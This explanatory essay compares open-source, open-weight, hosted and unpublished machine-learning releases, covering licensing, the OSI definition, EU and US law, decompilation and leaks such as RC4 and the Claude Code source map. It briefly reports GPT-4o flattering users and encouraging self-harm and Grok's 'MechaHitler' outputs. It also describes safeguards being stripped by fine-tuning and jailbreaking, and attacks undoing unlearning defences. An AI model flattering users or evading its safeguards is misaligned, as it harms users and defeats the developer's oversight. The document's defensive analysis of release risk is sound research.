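# Open, closed and unpublished machine-learning software, and what each reveals

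## What a machine-learning project can publish or withhold

Machine-learning software gets most of its behaviour from examples. Its developers write a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the data. Once the system works, the developer can publish everything that someone would need to study and rebuild it, release a copy that runs but is hard to read, keep it on company servers and let outsiders send it queries, announce results and withhold the rest, or tell nobody. This choice affects who can misuse the system, who can check the developer's claims about it, and how soon other groups can do the same thing.

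Public debate tends to divide these options into "open" and "closed", which Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called a false dichotomy. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, trace the habit to the history of open-source software, where openness mostly depended on one component, the source code. The word "closed" causes the most confusion, because people use it both for a program installed on a million laptops and for one that nobody outside its developer has seen.

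### An exchange from 2012

Readers of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, encountered that ambiguity in June 2012, after a user posted a link to notes from a startup class that the investor Peter Thiel was teaching at Stanford. The notes covered a conversation about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Scott Brown, one of the speakers, said that developers should treat their work with the reverence due to bombs or super-viruses.

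One commenter doubted that anyone was doing so. They hoped that researchers who saw signs of a breakthrough would stop, assess what they had and build in safety features before going further. Most of all, the commenter hoped that whoever made the key discoveries would not publish them in a way that let more reckless groups copy them.

One commenter took this as a case for closed source and predicted that the military and "megacorps" would be its biggest advocates. The discussion then moved to the government's past attempts to keep cryptography from citizens. One commenter thought such efforts eventually fail but sometimes slow things down, which helps whoever has early access.

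The hopeful commenter objected that the proposal was to hold off publishing altogether, which is different from publishing binaries without source code. Someone quibbled over the terms, replying that many software companies, including Google and Facebook, publish no binaries, and that software with private code is not open source whether or not a binary is in circulation. Someone then pointed out that a person who has the binary might be able to reverse engineer it, working out how the product is built by studying it. Publishing a binary is therefore a "guaranteed leak", whereas a developer who publishes nothing has a chance of secrecy, though a poor one if too many people are involved. There was also a complaint that nobody trusts, works with or helps a secretive software developer.

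The commenters disagreed partly about words and partly about facts. The words are easier to settle.

### Source code and binaries

Source code is the form of a program that people write and edit. A line of it might multiply "unit_price" by "number_of_items" and store the answer as "total", with a comment explaining that tax is added later. A processor cannot run that line directly. A program called a compiler first translates the source code into a binary, which is a file of much simpler instructions: fetch the number at one memory address, fetch the number at another, multiply them, and store the product at a third.

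Compiling source code into a binary loses information. Comments disappear, most names usually do too, and the compiler often reorders or merges steps to make the program faster. Many different source files could have produced the same binary, so no tool can be sure of recovering the original text. But the binary still contains all the instructions the processor needs, and a decompiler uses them to build a readable description of what the program does, with invented names in place of the lost ones.

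In an earlier draft of their article, Nobel and colleagues describe closed-source software as the default under copyright law. A program's author automatically holds exclusive rights over it, and users receive compiled files that they can run but not examine or alter. This is a fair description of the ordinary customer's position, but the 2012 remark about leaks concerned a customer with more skill and patience.

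Code is open source only if its author grants permission to use, change and share it, normally through a licence, because copyright still applies to code that anyone can read. Nobel and colleagues describe a growing class of "source-available" releases in which the developer shows the code but forbids changes, redistribution or commercial use.

Software that runs only on its owner's servers fits none of this neatly. Take a search engine. The company keeps the source code private, so the engine is closed source. The company also keeps the compiled program, because the program only ever runs in its own data centres, and the user gets a page of results. The same company may ship a phone app, and the app is a binary, but it contains little more than a text box and the means of sending the query; the ranking program stays behind. (The 2012 remark about Google and Facebook holds for their main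 services. Both companies were already shipping apps.)

Chatbots work the same way. David Evan Harris uses ChatGPT as his example of closed-source AI in a 2024 article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, which Nobel and colleagues quote. Its maker and a few vetted partners hold the software. Everyday users reach it through a web page, and businesses through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The term "closed source" alone therefore doesn't indicate whether outsiders have a copy.

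### The parts of a machine-learning project

Source code is nearly all of an ordinary program, but it may be only a small part of a machine-learning system. Nobel and colleagues list the parts in the order a system uses them. Training code, running on specialised chips, processes training data and produces weights. The weights, the architecture and a system prompt make up the complete model. When a user types something, the input first passes through operational controls such as safety filters. A second body of code, the inference code, then applies the model to the input and returns an answer. The system keeps logs of the exchange.

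The architecture is the plan of the calculation. In the simplest kind of neural network, each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, computes *f*(*Wx* + *b*) and passes the result to the next layer. The architecture fixes the number of layers, the length of each list and the function *f*, but not the weights, which are the values in the table *W* and the list *b*. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into another 1,000 has 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 1,001,000 weights.

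Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is noise. The training code runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Whatever the network learns is stored in the weights, so even someone with all of the training and inference code could not predict from it how the trained system will behave. A few hundred lines of code can define a language model whose seven billion weights, at two bytes each, fill 14 gigabytes.

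People sometimes compare a model's weights to a compiled binary because both can be run but are hard to read, though weights are much easier to modify usefully.

What a model can learn depends on its training data, which developers guard for reasons of privacy, copyright and competition that hardly arise with code. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is open to anyone, while ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is free only for non-commercial use. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Mistral 7B model but declined to give details of the data, citing competition in the field. Nobel and colleagues add that even a published dataset may not fully show how it was made, because its compilers may have filtered it with other models that outsiders cannot inspect.

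The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer attaches to the user's input, usually without showing it to the user. It changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. In July 2025 xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days the chatbot was calling itself "MechaHitler". An outsider who has the weights but lacks the prompt and filters therefore has a different product from the developer's, even though the model is the same. Some developers publish their prompts but not their weights. As of August 2025, Anthropic did so for its Claude models, while OpenAI and Google kept their prompts private.

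A project can also publish or withhold written material about its model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the components of a system by what outsiders can do with them. Some components give access to the model itself. Others help outsiders judge its risks, such as evaluation results, documentation and an account of how the developer collected the data. A third group helps with replication and includes the technical paper, the training code, settings such as the batch size (how many examples the network sees between adjustments) and records of how the error fell during training. The groups overlap, since nobody can rebuild the same model without its original training data, which Solaiman lists under risk analysis. A published benchmark score is an evaluation result, and outsiders cannot check it without access to the model.

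### Five release choices

Solaiman arranges generative systems on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. A slightly different division works better for the dispute of 2012. It treats web pages and APIs as one choice, because the model stays with the developer in both cases. It splits "fully closed" by whether the developer describes the system, because a description reveals something about it. It also adds a separate category for shipped binaries, which have no level of their own on Solaiman's gradient.

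In an open-source or open-weight release, the developer lets others download and use the model. A fully open-source release also includes what others need to study and change the system. The research collective EleutherAI met that standard when it released its GPT-J and GPT-Neo language models along with the Pile, the dataset it used to train them. An open-weight release includes the weights and usually the architecture, but may leave out the data and the training code. Much of what companies call "open source" is open-weight. Meta released its Llama models without training data or training code, under a licence that Nobel and colleagues describe as highly restrictive.

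A developer who ships a binary or model file also gives users a copy, but as a product to use. For example, a phone keyboard that predicts the next word offline has a trained model in its files, but the developer has not documented that model for outsiders or invited anyone to change it.

A hosted model stays on the developer's servers. Shevlane introduced the term *structured access* for keeping it there deliberately. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises structured access as offering capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor users and revoke access.

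With results-only publication, outsiders see only a paper, a score or a demonstration. DeepMind's language model Gopher and Google's image generator Imagen had been published this way when Solaiman wrote. She warns that developers can cherry-pick what they show. For example, they might release only pictures of animals or human silhouettes, so nobody could judge how an image generator depicts people.

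The most closed option is unpublished development. According to Solaiman, a system's existence may be known only to a select group within the developer's organisation, even after training has finished.

| The developer publishes | Run it unsupervised | Inspect it | Modify it | Rebuild it | Keep it if the developer changes its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source or open weights | Yes, with enough hardware | Yes, for every part in the release | Yes, safeguards included | With data and training code, at the cost of a new training run; from weights alone, no | Yes |
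| A binary or model file | Yes, unless it has to contact the developer's server | Only by reverse engineering | With effort, and often against the licence | Not from the file alone | Yes, but without updates |
| A hosted model | No | Only through its answers | Only where the developer offers it | No; at most an imitation trained on its answers | No, apart from saved answers |
| Results only | No | Only what the developer chose to show | No | Only by repeating the work from the description | The published results |
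| Nothing | No | No | No | Only by independent discovery | Nothing to keep |

Several cells need a caveat. "Run it" assumes access to a powerful enough computer. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, which is whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on having the resources and skill to use it. Most home computers can't run a large model, so free weights may be useful in practice mainly to people who own or can rent the right chips. "Modify it" has exceptions in the hosted row. In August 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) treated this at the time as a notable exception among hosted services.

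The last column matters most for a developer who is unsure, because it shows which choices are irreversible. A developer can start with a hosted model and publish the weights a year later, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that open-weight models cannot be recalled. Users can also get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means wording requests so that the model ignores its restrictions. If a dangerous ability comes to light after release, the developer of a hosted model can block it for everyone the same day, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version, which users may not adopt.

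OpenAI used this asymmetry in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months, and studied possible harms between releases. Stability AI tried a shorter staged release in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which it offered as a hosted model before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer's choice therefore doesn't always determine what outsiders can get. Solaiman considers it unreliable to restrict a downloadable model to approved people, since any of them can share the file.

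A single model can also occupy more than one row. After publishing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI continued to offer it through DreamStudio, its web application. People could use the same model as customers of that hosted service, or download the file and run it without a company monitoring their use.

### What the 2012 claims would mean today

With the terms fixed, the commenters' factual claims become things that evidence could bear out or refute.

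The commenter's boldest claim is that a broadcast binary is a guaranteed leak, meaning a leak of the program's inner workings. Testing it requires finding out how much of a design skilled people recover from compiled programs and model files, and how much time and money they need. A copy can also leak a capability without revealing any of the design, because whoever holds it can run it.

Another claim is that a developer who publishes nothing may keep a secret, but that this becomes less likely as more people learn it. Leaks and thefts are relevant to this claim, as is independent discovery, which can end a secret even if no one who knew it revealed it.

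The remark about cryptography amounts to a claim that secrecy delays a capability's appearance elsewhere but never prevents it, and that the delay favours whoever is ahead. In a 2017 analysis of openness in AI development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether a longer delay is good for anyone else. The complaint that secretive developers get no help implies that secrecy also has a disadvantage, since outsiders should find faults in published systems of the kind that developers miss in private ones.

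The commenters said almost nothing about hosted models, apart from the aside about Google and Facebook. By their reasoning, hosting a model should be nearly as safe as publishing nothing, because the developer never distributes a binary. That holds only if the millions of answers users receive don't reveal the model.

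## Publishing the code, the data and the weights

A developer who wants to give outsiders all of an ordinary program can publish its source code under a suitable licence. Most programmers accept the definition of open source maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit founded in 1998. Source code may be only a small part of a machine-learning system, so in October 2024 the Initiative approved a separate Open Source AI Definition.

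### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative applies four freedoms from software to machine-learning systems: anyone may use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The freedom to modify is little use without the necessary materials, so the developer must also supply the "preferred form" for making modifications. This includes the weights, the complete code for training and running the system (including the code that filtered the data), and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

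The clause on data caused the most argument. A developer must describe all the training data, including any that it cannot share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered the data. It must also list the public datasets and any data that third parties supply or sell, and say where to find them. The clause does not require the developer to release the data.

The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) defends this choice with cases where publication would be unlawful or unfair. Patients may agree to let developers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to put the records online. European copyright law allows some training on copyrighted text but gives no right to redistribute it. Italy claims a state copyright over the statue of David, so a dataset that is lawful to share in one country may be unlawful in another.

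Some early critics rejected the compromise. FOSS Force (2025) went back to two of them shortly before the definition's first anniversary and found that neither had changed their mind. They were Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who co-founded the Initiative and wrote its original definition for software.

Much of the dispute is about whether training data are a model's source code. If they are, publishing only a description of the data is like publishing only a description of a program. The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* replies that people write the Linux kernel, can read it, and can reliably rebuild its binary from the source, whereas a language model acquires its behaviour in training, which even its creators struggle to repeat exactly. That is a fair point about rebuilding, but it is less useful to an auditor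 who wants to know whether the training data included a particular document. The same post also lists "all legally shareable data" among the things a developer should provide, which is more than the definition's own wording requires.

### A full release and a partial one

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, comes about as close to a complete release as any large project has. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The institute published the finished weights and the intermediate versions saved during training. It also published the first-stage training mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), the pool of 9 trillion from which it drew them, the training logs, and the code for cleaning the data, training the models and testing them. Researchers without a large cluster can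 work with a sample of 150 billion tokens.

Rebuilding the model would still be expensive. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips, or about 1.4 million chip-hours (1,024 × 56 × 24). At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $2.75 million. This figure covers one run of a recipe that already worked and excludes the research behind it, most of which an outsider with the full release can skip.

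Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is an open-weight model of the same size. Alibaba released the final weights but not the training data or the base model, which is the network before the last stages of training taught it to reason and follow instructions. A user may not notice much difference. In the institute's own tests, the updated Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, against 70.9 for Qwen. Qwen scored higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 90.2 to Olmo's 83.3.

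Many groups study reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, and most have used open-weight models whose training data is undisclosed. Some found that spurious rewards improved scores about as much as real ones. This can happen when a model has already been trained on the test questions, because almost any further training then brings out the answers. Outsiders can't check for this when the data is undisclosed. Ettinger and colleagues could compare their reinforcement-learning problems with the earlier training data and remove the overlap.

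Missing data also limit how open a model built on another model can be. The developers of DR Tulu, a research agent that searches the web, released its weights and their own training data and code. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) still excludes it from the fully open class because it was built on an open-weight model whose original data and recipe are not fully available.

### Are weights the binary of machine learning?

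Critics of the label "open source" sometimes say that weights are a binary. *AI Is Not Open-Source*, an anonymous web essay, compares a pre-trained model to an executable file that people can run but cannot inspect or modify. The essay is right that people cannot inspect a model, but mostly wrong that they cannot modify one.

Nobody can recover the training data or the recipe from the weights. At two bytes each, 32 billion weights fill 64 gigabytes. The 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's first training stage, at roughly four characters a token, come to about 22 terabytes, or some 340 times as much. Models memorise some passages, but most of the wording is lost. The filtering rules and the failed experiments leave even less trace. A developer who releases only the weights is therefore handing over something more like a finished product than a blueprint. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) uses the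 same comparison the other way round, likening open-weight models to a blueprint and closed models to the finished product, because customers can build on the open ones.

A user can fine-tune a model with its current weights and some new examples, without any of the original data. Fine-tuning applies the ordinary training rule to the new examples, changing each weight *w* to *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size. A common shortcut keeps each large table of weights *W* fixed and learns a correction to it, giving *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much smaller tables. If *W* is 1,000 × 1,000, *B* is 1,000 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 1,000, there are 2 × 8 × 1,000 = 16,000 values to learn instead of a million.

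Compiled programs can't be fine-tuned on examples, as published weights can. Someone who wants a word processor to check spelling in Welsh can't train the binary on a few thousand Welsh documents. They have to find the relevant instructions, work out what they do and rewrite them without breaking anything else.

The GNU General Public Licence, in a passage that All Things Open quotes, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". By this definition, weights are partly source code. When a developer's own engineers adapt its model for lawyers, they start from the weights too, because nobody edits a neural network by hand. But if they want a model that was never trained on a certain kind of document, they have to go back to the data and train again. The preferred form therefore depends on the change, which is a good reason for the Initiative to ask for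 weights, code and data information together.

The developer of a trained network also has less to hide than a company that ships only a binary. The company keeps readable source code that its customers lack, but no one has a readable version of a trained network. Even the people who made Olmo 3 cannot tell from its weights why it gives one answer rather than another.

A weights-only release therefore gives outsiders more than closed-source software does, but calling it open source overstates what they get. The Initiative's definition requires even "open source weights" to come with the data information and code used to produce them. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list OLMo and Pythia, an earlier research model, as meeting the definition, and Llama, Mixtral and Granite as failing it. A model whose developer published every file can still fail if its licence limits the number of users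 or forbids commercial use.

Stefano Maffulli, the Initiative's executive director, treats the label as one that a system either qualifies for or doesn't. Nobel and colleagues would grade each component separately, which gives a regulator more information. The two approaches are compatible as long as people say "open-weight" when they mean only that the weights are open.

### What the developer can no longer do

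Misuse requires only the weights, so a fully open release carries about the same risk of misuse as an open-weight one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI models to illustrate how a developer loses control of a model by publishing its weights. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. That August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could remove the file from the site, but existing copies would still work.

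The developer can also no longer monitor its users once they run the model on their own machines. It can restrict use only through the licence, which is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

The developer can't rely on its safeguards either. Anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out the filters around it, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals trained into it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Beyond the Binary* describes research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless,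 and standard tests often missed the change.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from hosted models. Several of the experiments did this through the fine-tuning services of companies that kept their weights private, though those companies could still respond.

### What outsiders gain

Researchers gain the most obvious benefit. After DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, independent groups could study the safety of a system close to the frontier without DeepSeek's permission or help. They could examine its internal calculations as well as its answers.

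Privacy matters more to organisations that handle sensitive records. Nobel and colleagues cite a Boston hospital where Meta's Llama 3.1 performed about as well as leading proprietary models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' details to a technology company. Pierre Stock, a vice president at Mistral, told CNN that financial firms like open models because they can build security defences around their own needs. Mistral sells to such firms, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but the technical point is sound.

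Open weights also let a customer run a model without relying on the company that made it. According to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep the data and operations separate. Airbnb could not do this if Alibaba offered Qwen only from its own servers. A customer with its own copy can also keep using the model if the developer raises prices or goes out of business.

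Auditing is the benefit that depends most on the data. Nobel and colleagues give this example of the dangers of openness. An investigator found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used public dataset on which popular image generators had been trained. The case also supports publishing data, since public access let the investigator look through the dataset. The same images in a private collection might have gone unnoticed.

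The weights and a permissive licence are enough for privacy and independence, but finding out how a model came to behave as it does also requires the data and training code. Once a developer has published the weights, adding these helps auditors a lot and gives little extra help to people who want to misuse the model. It also helps competitors, which is why Mistral kept its data private.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

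Several research groups have tried to build safeguards into the weights that further training cannot easily remove. Some train a finished model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, or to resist relearning it. They usually measure success by how many steps of further training it takes to restore the knowledge. A step is one update to the weights.

The inventors of these methods often report that the methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues give more weight to attacks by other teams, in which the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

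Filtering the training data relies on a different idea, that knowledge a model never had should be harder to recover. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and removed material related to biological threats from the data for some of them. A quick first stage cleared most documents, and a slower classifier judged the rest. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

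O'Brien's team then tried to put the missing knowledge back, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it, and the team reports that they outperformed earlier defences by more than a factor of ten. The team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

This is the best result so far for a safeguard that has to survive release, but Casper and colleagues (O'Brien among them) openly acknowledge its limits. The filter threw out many harmless documents. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer, and models with search tools can look for such material themselves. Thousands of training steps are also less of an obstacle than they sound, since they may take minutes and cost tens of dollars on a model of this kind.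 An attacker may have more trouble finding suitable text to train on, though nobody has established how much that slows an attacker down.

Filtering has had uneven results elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers tried a form of it with gpt-oss, but it was ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole scientific or engineering fields than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. It is especially difficult for computer security, because defenders learn from much the same material as attackers. The Initiative's definition also requires a fully open release to include the filtering code, which could help someone find the hazardous documents it is meant to remove.

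A developer can also delay publishing all of a model's weights, a step it can't reverse. It might keep some of the layers on its own servers while users run the others, and watch what people do before publishing the rest. Nobody yet knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers. Encrypting the model while letting people use it would in principle protect it better, but existing tools handle only tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model.

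### What a release adds to existing risk

No current safeguard is certain to hold, so a developer has to consider what harm the model could do without any. People can already use search engines, textbooks and earlier models to help them do harm, so Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for focusing on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to the risk that already exists.

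Their test has six steps. The analyst names a specific threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and considers the existing defences. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found little evidence that open models add risk in automated searches for software flaws, but they found considerable added risk from fake intimate images of real people.

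OpenAI reasoned in a similar way before it released gpt-oss in 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. It may have been slightly better than other open-weight models at biology, but it did not advance the frontier by much. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

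The marginal-risk test can miss accumulated risk because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten successive models each increase the number of people able to carry out some attack by 5%. Each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small, but the total has grown by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Measuring every model against what was available at a fixed date, such as 2022, would capture the accumulation, but it would also attribute earlier developers' increases to the latest one.

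The choice of comparison can also mislead. A hosted model whose filters usually block dangerous requests gives people less help with them than an equally capable published model would. Comparing a new model with older open ones is reassuring only if someone knows how dangerous the older ones are. *Beyond the Binary* warns that, without advance testing and tracking, people may not discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold until after its release.

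The test is still better than judging a model as if it were the only source of help. It shows whether this release makes much difference today, but not how much total risk is acceptable.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its requirements. Article 53 requires all developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, unless they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence.

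The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret the exemption narrowly. A model doesn't qualify if its licence restricts it to research or imposes special terms above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences have done. Developers that charge for access to the model can't claim the exemption either.

The exemption from those two duties ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Developers of all such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering, whether or not the weights are public. A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that gives 6 × 32 billion weights × 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations,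 roughly a tenth of the threshold.

Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for not requiring open datasets. The compulsory summary partly meets that complaint, but it tells outsiders much less than the Initiative's "data information" would. A developer can therefore qualify for the European exemption with a model that the Initiative would not call open source. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges that developers who must manage systemic risk can hardly monitor a model after publishing its weights. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code encourages them to put safeguards in place before release and to give clear warnings to the people who build on the model.

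The United States encourages open release and imposes no special federal test on it. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models and, in a passage that FedScoop quotes, says the country needs "leading open models founded on American values". Nobel and colleagues point out that the plan treats open source and open weights as much the same thing.

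An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 added a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to advanced models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order expressly disclaims any intention to require a licence or advance clearance to develop or publish a model. In August, officials told American companies that the scheme would not cover open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter cited by CNN and by The Straits Times in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's sources said this was the position "at least for now".

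The exclusion means the scheme covers models that a developer can still withdraw or repair, but omits those for which a test before release is the last chance to act. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells hosted models, had called for mandatory reviews of both kinds. US officials have worried mainly about where open weights come from. Reuters reports that they have discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but have stopped short of restricting the models.

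## What a shipped program reveals about its source code

A company can sell a program without showing anyone its source code, but every customer gets a binary to study. Someone in the 2012 discussion called this a "guaranteed leak". How much the binary reveals about the source code depends partly on the programming language and partly on what the developers removed before shipping.

### One function, before and after compiling

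The C function below sets the learning rate for a training run, the step size *η* in the fine-tuning rule. The rate rises steadily from zero to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 updates and then stays there. At update 500, for example, it is 0.0003 × 500 / 2,000 = 0.000075.

```c
// Ramp up slowly. The March run diverged without this.
double learning_rate(int step) {
    int warmup_steps = 2000;
    double peak_rate = 0.0003;
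    if (step < warmup_steps)
        return peak_rate * step / warmup_steps;
    if (step == warmup_steps)
        puts("warm-up finished");
    return peak_rate;
}
```

Suppose the developer compiles this and strips out the list of names that compilers can keep for debugging, as companies commonly do before shipping. A customer who put the binary through a decompiler would see something like this:

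```c
double FUN_00101180(int param_1) {
    if (param_1 < 2000)
        return (param_1 * 0.0003) / 2000.0;
    if (param_1 == 2000)
        puts("warm-up finished");
    return 0.0003;
}
```

The recovered function behaves exactly like the original. It makes the same two tests in the same order (the control flow) and contains both constants and the text string. The library function `puts`, which prints a line of text, usually keeps its name because the operating system has to look it up by name.

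The decompiler generated the name `FUN_00101180` from the function's address in memory, and the two named constants now appear as bare numbers. Someone who has trained neural networks would still recognise a warm-up schedule in about a minute. They would not learn that a run in March had failed without one, or whether the developer had tried 500 updates before settling on 2,000. A competitor might value those facts more than the formula, since knowing them could help it avoid a failed run.

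Compilers can obscure the arithmetic too. If allowed to rearrange calculations, a compiler may divide 0.0003 by 2,000 in advance and store only 0.00000015, leaving the reader to work out where that number came from. A commercial program may also contain tens of thousands of functions with names like `FUN_00101180`, so finding the interesting one can take longer than understanding it. If the program includes a trained neural network, the decompiler recovers the code that runs it, but understanding the network itself is a separate task.

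### Python and JavaScript

Much machine-learning code is in Python, which people usually distribute as source code. Python can also store a program as bytecode, a more compact form that the Python interpreter runs. But bytecode keeps the names of functions and variables, partly because the interpreter uses them to look things up as the program runs. Decompiling the training schedule from ordinary bytecode would recover everything except the comment, including the names `learning_rate`, `warmup_steps` and `peak_rate`.

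JavaScript, the language of web pages, also normally reaches the user as text. Companies "minify" it first with a tool that deletes comments, shortens names and puts the program on a few very long lines. The training schedule might begin `function r(t){return t<2e3?`, where `2e3` means 2,000. Any code editor can restore the line breaks, but not the names or comments.

Minifying also makes errors hard for developers to trace, because an error report may give the location as line 1, column 48,210. The minifying tool can therefore produce a source map, a file that links each position in the minified text to the matching place in the original. The map lists the original files and can include their full text, comments included, in a field called `sourcesContent`. Developers can keep the map private and ship only the minified program.

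### RC4

RC4 is the classic case of a secret design inside products that many people owned. Ron Rivest devised the cipher in 1987 for RSA Data Security, a company he had co-founded. It turns a secret key into a long stream of random-looking bytes and combines them with a message, so that someone with the same key can reverse the process. The method is very short. It shuffles the numbers from 0 to 255 into an order that depends on the key. For each byte of output, it then swaps two of them and uses their sum to pick a third.

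RSA treated the RC4 cipher as a trade secret and licensed it in toolkits that other companies built into products such as Lotus Notes. In September 1994 someone anonymously posted source code for it to the Cypherpunks mailing list. The code soon spread to the Usenet group sci.crypt and then to many other sites. People with licensed copies ran both versions on the same keys and got the same output. RSA had trademarked the name RC4, so programmers called the public version "alleged RC4" or ARCFOUR.

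Nobody has publicly established how the code got out. The person who posted it to sci.crypt claimed it was compatible with the compiled module in RSA's toolkits. If so, the poster had a binary to test against, but may not have derived the code from it. A skilled engineer could certainly have decompiled something so short, and people often tell the story that way, but someone with access to RSA's source code could also have leaked it.

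Either way, the secret lasted about seven years. RSA lost exclusive control of the method, but customers' messages did not become readable, because their protection depended on the keys. Companies kept using RC4 for two decades, including for web traffic. Cryptographers could now study it openly and found increasingly serious weaknesses, and in 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force banned it from the protocol that secures web connections.

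### How the Claude Code source got out

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. It runs on the customer's computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands as directed by a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. Customers could install it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

On 31 March 2026 a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, announced on X that version 2.1.88 of the package contained its own source map. The file was 59.8 megabytes and covered about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, the map was included by mistake because Bun, the tool Anthropic used to bundle the program, generates source maps by default, and source maps were not on the list of files to leave out of the package. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* also blamed a known bug in Bun. AkitaOnRails'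 *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) quotes a reply from Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who denied this and said the bug was in a development server that Claude Code does not use.

According to cloudmagazin and NodeSource, the map contained the source code and also referred to an archive of it, which reconciles accounts that otherwise differ. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, while Trend Micro and cloudmagazin (2026) say that the full text was in the map's `sourcesContent` field. The file was also large enough to hold the code, since 512,000 lines at 40 characters each come to about 20 megabytes, which leaves room for the position data and for other people's libraries. Anyone who had downloaded the package therefore already had the source. The archive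 was a second route to it, and probably got more attention because Shou's post linked directly to a hosted archive, as VentureBeat (2026) reports.

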